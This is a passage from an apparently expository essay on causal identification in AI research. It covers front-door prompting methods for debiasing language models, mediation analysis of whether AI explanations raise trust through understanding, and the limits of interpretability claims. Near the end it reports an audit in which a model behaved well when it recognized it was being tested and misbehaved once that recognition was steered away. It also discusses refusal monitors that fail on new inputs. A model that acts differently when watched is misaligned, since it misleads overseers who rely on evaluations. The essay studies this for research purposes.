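Guo and colleagues focus on the last of these problems. When a hidden cause affects the treatment, the mediator and the outcome, the effect is generally not identifiable. They note that critics of the front-door criterion often say its conditions are rarely met in practice. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* reports that the method is virtually absent from the social sciences. Medical researchers have used it more recently. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) describes a study of whether stroke patients should wait for a specialized ambulance, where the mediator is the time until they received clot-dissolving treatment.

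One remedy is to measure proxies, which are observable consequences of the hidden cause. If the hidden cause is technical background, the proxies might be a quiz score and the number of technical questions a user asks. Guo and colleagues prove that two suitable proxies can make the effect identifiable again, even if other hidden causes affect both reading and trust. But the proxies must satisfy independence conditions and vary enough with the hidden cause, and researchers cannot confirm this from the data.

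The criterion is more believable when something close to chance determines the mediator. Suppose network faults sometimes stop a panel from loading after a user clicks on it. Clicking is the cause, the appearance of the text is the mediator, and enthusiasm may affect both clicking and trust. Network faults probably have little to do with enthusiasm. However, users who get an error message may trust the service less, which would be an effect of clicking that bypasses the text. Positivity may also fail, because the formula requires some users who saw the text without clicking, and there may be none. If there are none, the company could estimate the effect of the text only among those who clicked.

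### Chain of thought as the mediator

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Prompting*, used the front-door criterion to try to correct biased answers from language models. In their graph, the prompt X affects the answer A only through the chain of thought R, while an unobserved cause U affects the prompt and the answer:

X → R → A, with X ← U → A

U stands for bias that the model picked up from its training data. To estimate P(r | do(x)), the method samples many chains of thought for one prompt, clusters similar ones, and takes the share of chains in each cluster. It then chooses one representative chain per cluster and, for each, adds similar worked examples to the prompt that include both a wrong chain and a corrected one. The model uses these examples to improve its chain and answer again several times. The final answer is the one with the most votes, where each vote is weighted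 by the size of the cluster it came from.

Suppose 60% of the original chains are in one cluster and 40% in another. After seeing the worked examples, the model answers "yes" in 30% of its attempts from the first cluster and 90% from the second. The weighted vote for "yes" is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54, so "yes" wins even though "no" is the more common answer in the larger cluster. Zhang and colleagues report strong results on seven datasets.

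In a later paper, *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add external knowledge E, such as retrieved passages, to the graph. E can influence both the query and the reasoning, which violates the second front-door condition, but it is observed, so they adjust for it using a method called conditional front-door adjustment. They also create altered versions of the passages by replacing the entities most relevant to the query. They report higher accuracy and robustness than existing prompting methods.

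Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought*, use a classifier to choose between the two versions of the criterion, based on the style of reasoning each question seems to need. Arithmetic questions get the standard version, questions that combine several pieces of information get the conditional one, and for the rest the choice depends on whether the prompt includes external knowledge. They also replace the full chain of thought with a short sketch, and report better accuracy with fewer tokens. They acknowledge that the identifying conditions may not hold for every task, but their classifier only recognizes types of question, so it cannot check whether a hidden cause is present.

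### Whether the graph fits a language model

The first front-door condition excludes any direct route from the prompt to the answer. A language model reads the prompt again when it writes the answer, so this route always exists, although it may have no effect on some tasks. Fu and colleagues found direct effects of the instruction in many combinations of model and task.

This condition also conflicts with one of Zhang and colleagues' reasons for introducing U, which is that earlier work suggested models follow a latent concept or implicit reasoning instead of the chain of thought they write. If so, the prompt affects the answer by a route that bypasses the text. The prompt also causes the implicit reasoning, so the arrow should run X → U, which makes U a second mediator rather than a shared cause.

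The third condition requires that no unobserved cause affect both the reasoning and the answer. Zhang and colleagues ignore confounders of the reasoning to simplify the graph, observing that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong only at the last step. Yet they also say that bias leads models to write incoherent chains of thought, which would require an arrow from U to R. With that arrow, U affects the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and the effect is generally not identifiable.

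When a model's prompt is fully recorded, this premise may be safer than they suggest, because the activations at the end of the prompt do not confound the relationship between the reasoning and the answer. Hidden reasoning that varies between runs can still confound it.

### Bias in the weights

A shared cause of the prompt and the answer must influence the prompt. When an experimenter writes the prompt, the model's weights have no influence on it, and they are the same in every run. They cannot confound the effect of the prompt, so

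P(a | do(x)) = P(a | x)

and the experimenter can measure this by running the prompt many times.

The model may still be biased. Suppose income confounded postcode and defaults in a lender's old records, so people in one postcode defaulted more often only because they had lower incomes. A model trained on those records may learn to refuse applicants from that postcode, whatever their income. Changing the postcode in the prompt would then change the answer. This bias is part of the prompt's effect on the model, so a more accurate estimate of the effect would include it. Removing it would require changing the model or the prompt.

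Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues come close to this point when they treat the query as a constant rather than a random variable. Zhao and colleagues use this to drop a sum over queries from their formula, which leaves

P(A | do(Q)) = Σ_e Σ_c P(c | Q, e) P(A | c, Q, e) P(e)

where c is the chain of thought. But summing over every possible chain gives

Σ_c P(c | Q, e) P(A | c, Q, e) = P(A | Q, e)

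so the formula is simply Σ_e P(A | Q, e) P(e). The chain of thought has disappeared from it. What remains is ordinary adjustment for the external knowledge, without any correction for U. If the external knowledge is fixed too, the formula gives the model's usual distribution of answers to the prompt.

Keeping the sum over prompts causes a different problem. The front-door formula would require placing the reasoning about one loan application after every other application and averaging the answers. A sentence about one applicant's low income would almost never follow an application that states a high income, so positivity would nearly fail. An experimenter could insert the sentence anyway, but would then be measuring how the model handles a contradiction. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by changing only the worked examples, because editing the test question would change its meaning. This is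 sensible prompt design, but it doesn't produce the average that the formula requires.

In usage logs, the model version could confound the effect of prompts on answers. People might write different prompts for a newer version, and that version might also give different answers. But the version would almost certainly change the reasoning too, so the reasoning would not meet the front-door criterion. It would be simpler to record the version and adjust for it.

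### Better accuracy and the causal graph

These methods may well improve accuracy, but that does not show that their graphs are right. Showing a model similar problems with corrected mistakes and letting it try again could help whether or not U exists. An experiment could test whether the weighting adds anything by giving a baseline the same examples and the same number of attempts, but a positive result would show only that the weights are useful.

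Accuracy also doesn't measure the causal effect. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to find an actress's middle name from a cast list and some background text. Three of its five chains of thought ended with "Jaret", which was wrong, and two with "Marie", which was right. A majority vote would choose Jaret, but their method chose Marie, which they describe as the answer on which the query has the larger causal effect.

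Five runs are too few to estimate the rates well, but suppose the model would keep answering Jaret 60% of the time. Since the experimenter set the query, 60% is the probability of Jaret under do(Q). A graph that ranked Marie first would give the correct answer but misestimate the effect of the query. To test such a graph, researchers should compare its estimate of P(A | do(Q)) with the model's actual answers to the query, including the wrong ones.

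### Direct and indirect effects

In experiments on trust, researchers can randomize who sees an explanation, which removes any shared cause of display and trust. They can then estimate the total effect without the front-door criterion. Mediation analysis is meant to estimate how much of that effect passes through understanding. Unlike the front-door criterion, it allows the explanation to affect trust directly, for example because users like how the text looks.

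Let M(1) be the understanding a person would have with the explanation and M(0) the understanding they would have without it. Let T(e, m) be their trust if we set the display to e and their understanding to m. One way to split the total effect is

indirect effect = T(1, M(1)) − T(1, M(0))

direct effect = T(1, M(0)) − T(0, M(0))

The two add up to T(1, M(1)) − T(0, M(0)), the total effect. Both involve T(1, M(0)), the trust of someone who sees the explanation but understands only as much as they would have without it. Researchers cannot observe this trust directly in any experiment. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, note that some statisticians are uncomfortable with such quantities for this reason.

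Imai and colleagues show that data identify the average direct and indirect effects under positivity and two assumptions that they together call "sequential ignorability". First, among people with the same recorded traits from before the experiment, display must be unrelated to the understanding and trust they would have under either display. Second, among people with the same display and the same recorded traits, understanding must be unrelated to how much they would trust the model at any given level of understanding. Assigning the display by coin toss guarantees the first assumption but not the second.

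In their main example, 136 students each watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. The original researchers wanted to know whether the reports changed tolerance for the Klan by changing how much students valued public order. They assigned the reports at random, but even among students who saw the same report, political ideology could have influenced both how much they valued public order and how much they tolerated the Klan.

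Recording a common cause of understanding and trust is not always enough to identify an explanation's direct and indirect effects. Imai and colleagues point out that researchers need a further assumption if the explanation itself affects the common cause. For example, an explanation might make the software look professional, and this impression might raise both reported understanding and trust.

### Understanding and trust in an experiment

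In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) studied charts that show how a machine learning model reached its predictions. They recruited 128 people online and showed each of them seven charts twice, once alone and once with an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. A random half saw all the charts without explanations first, and the others saw the explained versions first. After each chart, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they understood how the model worked and whether they trusted its prediction.

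The explanations raised understanding by 0.35 points and trust by 0.26 points on average. Truss and colleagues then calculated how much each person's average ratings had changed and regressed the change in trust on the change in understanding. The slope was 0.682, which means that people whose understanding rose by one point more than others' tended to have a rise in trust about 0.68 points larger. This gives

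indirect effect = 0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.239

direct effect = 0.255 − 0.239 = 0.016

The 95% interval for the indirect effect is 0.115 to 0.380, while the direct effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If these estimates are taken at face value, almost all of the increase in trust came from better understanding. The split was similar in a separate sample of 63 people who saw explanations by GPT-4o, with an indirect effect of 0.254 and a direct effect of 0.045.

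The total effect on trust is less certain than it appears from the main result. When Truss and colleagues used only the first half of each person's session, before anyone had seen both versions, the effect on understanding was still 0.35, but the effect on trust was only 0.095, with an interval from −0.126 to 0.315. They say the effect on trust lost significance because this comparison is much less precise. That may be right, since the interval includes the main estimate of 0.26. But people who have seen both versions may also guess which one the researchers expect them to rate higher.

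Some of the explanations also gave participants a reason for trust that had little to do with how the model worked. For example, in the scenario about faulty circuit boards, participants read that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. Dropping the two scenarios with such favourable figures lowered the effect on trust to 0.208, so the figures do not explain most of the effect.

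### Responsiveness as a rival explanation

Comparing each person's ratings with and without explanations cancels out the effect of any trait that adds the same amount to both, such as general enthusiasm for AI. Traits that determine how much the ratings change can still bias the comparison. For example, some people may react strongly to any written explanation, want to please the researchers, or give more extreme ratings.

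Suppose that each person has a responsiveness s, which averages 1 across people, and that an explanation raises their understanding by 0.35s and their trust by 0.26s. Suppose also that understanding has no effect on trust.

| Responsiveness | Change in understanding | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The changes lie on a straight line through zero with a slope of 0.26/0.35 ≈ 0.74. Mediation analysis would give an indirect effect of 0.35 × 0.74 = 0.26 and a direct effect of zero, so it would attribute the entire increase in trust to understanding, even though understanding had no effect on trust. The reported slope of 0.682 is close to 0.74, and random error in the ratings of understanding would lower the slope in this example too.

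There is evidence that people vary in their responsiveness. People who rarely used tools for explaining AI gained more than frequent users on both measures, and a statistical test strongly favoured a model in which the effects differed between people. But we would also expect these patterns if understanding affects trust, since people whose understanding rose more would then gain more trust.

The effect could also run the other way, because people who trust a prediction may feel that they understand it. The participants gave both ratings together, so the timing doesn't show which changed first. The regression doesn't show the direction either. Reversing it, using the reported spread of the two changes, would attribute about 0.22 of the 0.35-point rise in understanding to increased trust.

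Truss and colleagues caution that the indirect effect does not by itself establish a causal mechanism, because they measured understanding but did not manipulate it separately. They add that a plausible-sounding text might raise trust through an illusion of understanding. So even if the effect does pass through rated understanding, the ratings may reflect a feeling of understanding rather than knowledge of how the model works.

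### Changing understanding separately

An experiment could test the rival explanation by giving a random half of the participants a short lesson on how the model works, separately from the explanations. If the lesson raised understanding by 0.35 points and the slope of 0.682 were causal, trust would rise by about 0.24 points. In the responsiveness example, trust would not rise. The test works only if the lesson affects trust solely through understanding, but people may also trust a company more because it offers lessons.

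In two of their maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues similarly varied how much effort it took to understand the explanations. They measured reliance rather than trust, and making an explanation easier to understand can also change its length or appearance, so these studies do not settle the question about trust.

Even a perfect experiment on understanding would not fully identify the indirect effect. Suppose explanations raise understanding by 0.70 points in half of the participants, whose trust does not depend on understanding. In the other half, explanations do not affect understanding, but each point of understanding raises trust by 1.36 points. One experiment would correctly find that explanations raise understanding by 0.35 points on average, and another that a point of understanding raises trust by 0.68 points on average. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of 0.24, but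 the true indirect effect is zero, because explanations improve understanding only in participants whose trust does not depend on it. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) states that researchers cannot enforce the second part of sequential ignorability even by randomization, and recommends sensitivity analysis instead.

Imai and colleagues also consider sensitivity analysis essential. Here, that means calculating how much of the slope a shared cause would have to produce to overturn the conclusion. A rough version is possible with the figures from Truss and colleagues. The changes in understanding had a standard deviation of 0.748, but using a model of the individual ratings, they estimated a standard deviation of only 0.490 for the explanations' effect on understanding. If the rest of the variation is noise unrelated to trust, real differences between people make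 up (0.490/0.748)² ≈ 43% of the variance. Responsiveness alone would then produce a slope of about 0.43 × 0.74 = 0.32, a little under half of the reported 0.682.

Subtracting 0.32 leaves a slope of 0.36, which makes the indirect and direct effects about 0.13 each. Understanding would then account for half of the increase in trust rather than nearly all of it. The indirect effect would be zero only if some other shared cause produced the remaining 0.36. One candidate is a participant's mood, which could raise both ratings in only one half of the session.

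## What identifiability rules out for claims about model internals

Experimenters who have a neural network's weights can come close to setting any internal value while leaving everything else alone, which they can't do with a person's understanding. They can read every activation, overwrite some of them partway through a run and let the network compute the rest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) counts this access as an advantage over other sciences. Overwriting the activations H with values h and running the network many times gives P(y | do(h)), so an unobserved cause shared by H and the output y is not the main obstacle to measuring what a particular edit does.

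Choosing the variables is the harder problem. Claims about a network's internals refer to concepts such as honesty, refusal or postcodes, and researchers have to decide which combinations of the network's numbers represent them. They could know the effect of every possible edit and still be unable to settle on a single explanation of the network.

An invented network has two activations, a and b. Both are 1.5 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, and the network refuses if a + b is greater than 1. One researcher might say that the network adds up two warning signals, a and b. Another might define u = a + b and v = a − b, and say that the network has one refusal signal, u, and an irrelevant quantity, v. Any edit to a and b is also an edit to u and v. For example, setting a to 0 on a harmful request lowers u from 3 to 1.5 and v from 0 to −1.5. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour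 in every experiment, so no experiment can favour one of them.

### Three levels of claims about refusal

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that anyone making a claim about a network's internals should specify

- the estimand;
- the intervention class, which is the set of manipulations that the claim concerns, such as replacing one layer's activations with those from another prompt;
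- the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart.

An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class and a different value for other classes. We can then tell from the evidence which class is correct, but not which hypothesis within it.

New kinds of intervention can split an equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, if every angry message in a dataset is about late deliveries, an analysis of those messages can't separate the model's representation of anger from its representation of deliveries. Adding messages that vary one without the other might make it possible to separate them.

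They illustrate the three levels of causal question with a model that refuses some requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses | Editing this layer changes refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or the edit will work on new jailbreaks |
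| For one harmful request that the model granted, a different activation would have led to refusal | The edit would have caused refusal in this run | The edit would cause refusal on other prompts |

For the probe, confounding is still a problem, because earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both these activations and refusal.

Joshi and colleagues say that single-case claims need a structural model that specifies what stays fixed, and that researchers mostly can't verify such claims. This seems too pessimistic for edits to particular activations, because an experimenter who has stored the input and the sampler's random numbers can rerun the same case with one layer overwritten. Claims about concepts, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognized the danger", are harder to verify. Several edits might count as making the model recognize the danger, and they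 might not all lead to refusal.

### How papers word their claims

Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. For each claim, they compared the level of causal question that the paper's method can answer with the level that the claim's wording suggests. Of the 185 claims they could score, readers could take 53.5% to be stronger than the evidence. The gap was usually one level, as when researchers edited some activations and then described "the circuit" for a task, which suggests there is only one. In 12.4% of claims the gap was two levels, as when researchers trained a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" a property.

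These figures depend heavily on the scoring. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation, with some human checks. When the same model scored the claims again from a single fixed prompt, the figure fell from 53.5% to 41.9%. Excusing conventional phrases such as "the circuit" would lower the original figure to 47.0%. Seven language models scored every claim, but all seven gave the wording the same level in only 34.4% of cases. The scoring ignored hedging, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes".

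The scoring rules place "encodes" at the highest level, but the paper's checklist for researchers treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association, which a probe would be enough to support. Joshi and colleagues stress that the pilot measures how readers could interpret the wording, not what the researchers meant or whether their findings are correct.

### Information that the model does not use

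In the invented network, c predicts refusal perfectly, so a probe would find it, but the probe could not show that changing c never changes the output. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments by Elazar and co-workers, who found no correlation between how accurately a probe can extract a property and how much that property matters to the model's task.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it ran many tests without correcting for their number. The paper does something similar with BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights so that it has learned nothing. Some of its activations still correlated with whether sentences from film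 reviews were positive or negative, and a probe could predict the sentiment from the activations with some success.

Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. The probe may have succeeded because random weights still give different words different activations, which would let it learn the words that people use in bad reviews. The network would then only be passing along information from the text. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that sparse autoencoders and methods that test causal hypotheses have also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

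The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomized versions of the network. If a probe does better on the trained network than on each of 20 random ones, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. This would be evidence that training made the property easier to decode. To find out whether the model uses the property, researchers would still have to change the model's representation of it and see whether the output changes.

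### Sufficient components and steering vectors

An edit can show that a component is sufficient to produce a behaviour without showing that it is necessary. Setting a to 1.5 on a harmless request makes the invented network refuse, but if we set a to 0 on a harmful request, the network still refuses because b is still 1.5. The same is true if we swap a and b. A researcher who removed one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, but removing both stops the refusals.

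Real networks have this kind of redundancy too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a "hydra effect", in which removing a component does not change the behaviour because other pathways compensate. Joshi and colleagues endorse testing components both by adding their activity where it is absent and by removing it where it is present. In the invented network, this would show that a is sufficient but not necessary. It would not find the backup, because finding it requires removing components in combination. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads and 12 other blocks, so there are 12,090 pairs to test and 620,620 groups of three.

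A related problem arises with steering vectors, which are sets of numbers that an experimenter adds to a model's activations to push its behaviour towards, for example, refusal. In the invented network, adding (2, 0), (1, 1) or (3, −1) to the pair (a, b) raises the sum by 2 and makes the network refuse harmless requests. These vectors can't all be the network's representation of refusal. The last one produces a state, a = 3 and b = −1, that no ordinary request produces.

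Joshi and colleagues make the same point about real steering vectors, which may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally use. A successful vector shows that researchers can control the behaviour. To argue that the vector is also a variable in the model's own computation, they need further evidence, for example that it works in other contexts and has few side effects.

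### Counting the explanations of small networks

To explain a behaviour, researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that behaves like the whole on some task. The invented network has at least two, a and b. Each produces the right decision on every ordinary request when the other is held at 0.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for all the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check whether either input is the only 1.

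They tried two common strategies. In the first, they ran every possible circuit by itself, kept those that computed XOR without error, and looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical operation consistent with its activity. In the second, they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each match by replacing those neurons' activations with those from a different input and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They counted a match as perfect if it passed every test.

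| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR without error | 85 |
| Average number of interpretations per circuit | 535.8 |
| Combinations of circuit and interpretation | 45,543 |
| Perfect matches for two candidate algorithms | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms had perfect matches, so even the second strategy, which uses interventions, did not show which algorithm the network runs.

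As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no valid explanation. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

The counts exaggerate the number of different ideas about what a network does, because the same algorithm in two sets of neurons counts as two explanations. But two different algorithms passed every test, regardless of how explanations are counted.

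It is less clear how far the result extends to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on more logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, up to about four operations. Language models perform many more tasks, so they may also have fewer explanations. But the problem remained when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these could complete any valid circuit in the earlier layers, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to go away in larger models should show why.

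*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing more kinds of intervention if several pathways in the network can each produce the behaviour, since more evidence can help in that case. If many different models fit the same observations, it recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation. Preferring the simplest explanation is one way to do this, but in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, that preference did not narrow the candidates to one.

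### Seven analytic choices

Méloux and colleagues fixed the criteria and found many explanations that met them. In practice, analysts also use different criteria. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched GPT-2 small for circuits that complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Mahale varied seven choices in the search, including how to remove a component, how to score a circuit and which prompts to use. Every option came from a published implementation.

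Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program turned each circuit into the kind of statement a company might file with a regulator, about whether the behaviour depended mainly on early, middle or late layers and how widely it was distributed. The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) to late layers.

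Much of this disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale left size out of the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections all led to the same statement, but so did random circuits of that size. Among smaller circuits, 34% to 58% of the full statements disagreed, depending on size.

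Size also affects another of Mahale's results, that the median pair of circuits had only 4% of their combined connections in common. About 18% of pairs consist of a circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000. These pairs can't have more than 0.1% in common, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one.

The circuits do contain some information. With size held fixed, their statements disagreed in 27.5% of pairs, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. But different circuits got different examples right, with hardly more agreement than chance, so they were not just the same mechanism in different places. Some of the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so a careful analyst might have rejected them.

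Two analysts who use different scores may be estimating different things, so their disagreement does not always mean that one question has two answers. But requiring everyone to use the same score would lower the original figure from 73.2% to 59.4%. Mahale tested only one small model on one task and had not yet run a planned replication on a second model.

### Whether useful results are enough

Some researchers reply that they don't need a unique explanation as long as their methods work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on practical problems. The team now measures progress with "proxy tasks", which stand in for the real goal and have outcomes that can be checked.

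In one of the team's examples, an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests but often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The auditors could learn from this that the original result was too reassuring, even if other vectors would have worked just as well.

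Joshi and colleagues respond that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Suppose a monitor for the invented network predicts refusal whenever a is greater than 1, and it is right about every request we test. Then a new kind of harmful request produces a = 0 and b = 1.5. The network refuses, but the monitor predicts it will comply. A monitor based on a + b would have been right, but the original tests could not show that it was better. Joshi and colleagues list similar failures in real models, including edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when somebody paraphrases the question.

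This is a good reason not to generalize from a single set of tests, but it does not make uniqueness essential. If every explanation in the equivalence class makes the same predictions for the conditions in which people will use the model, it doesn't matter which one is right. Researchers can also test new conditions directly. The Google DeepMind team expected probes based on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data than other probes, but found on a proxy task that they mostly did not. Direct tests are less help when nobody has anticipated the conditions or when they are too dangerous to create, so researchers then need to know which explanations remain and where their predictions differ.

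### Representations behind both reports and answers

An explanation of a model's internals can help determine whether the model's stated reasoning and answers share a cause, even if it isn't the only possible explanation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which accompanies Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes experiments on internal representations that influence both what a model says about its thinking and how it reasons.

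The researchers found these representations by estimating how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the model's tendency to produce each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effects over 1,000 prompts to get a vector for each token. The averaging is meant to find concepts that the model is ready to put into words in general, rather than in just one context.

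They then intervened on these vectors. In one kind of edit, they swapped the strengths of two words' vectors in an activation and left the rest unchanged. When they suppressed the vectors, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the representations the training had added largely reversed the improvement.

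If R is one of these representations, the graph is report ← R → answer. R is a shared cause that researchers can observe and change, unlike the unobserved cause in the bow graph. Swapping R identifies the effect of that swap on the report and on the answer, but does not show whether the report itself affects the answer or whether the two share other causes.

The effect on reports is partly built in, because the method selects vectors for their effect on what the model says. The effect on reasoning is better evidence, at least if the answer doesn't just repeat the word whose vector the researchers changed. But suppressing the vectors could harm reasoning just by disrupting the network, since complex tasks may be more fragile than fluent writing. Researchers could test for this by removing equally large parts of the activations that don't belong to these vectors.

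The vectors also don't describe the model's thoughts uniquely. There are more vectors than the activations have dimensions, so many different combinations of them can produce the same activation. The researchers favour combinations of only a few vectors, but call the exact limit somewhat arbitrary. The method also misses concepts that need more than one token, although the researchers describe extensions for these.

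Such an experiment could provide evidence about whether the loan model's explanation is faithful. Suppose the model refuses an applicant and gives low income as the reason, while the vector for "postcode" is strongly active. An experimenter swaps that vector with the one for an unrelated word, and the model approves the loan. If the model still mentions low income when asked about the applicant again, the swap changed the decision but not the stated reason. That is evidence against the explanation, even if many other sets of vectors would describe the network equally well.
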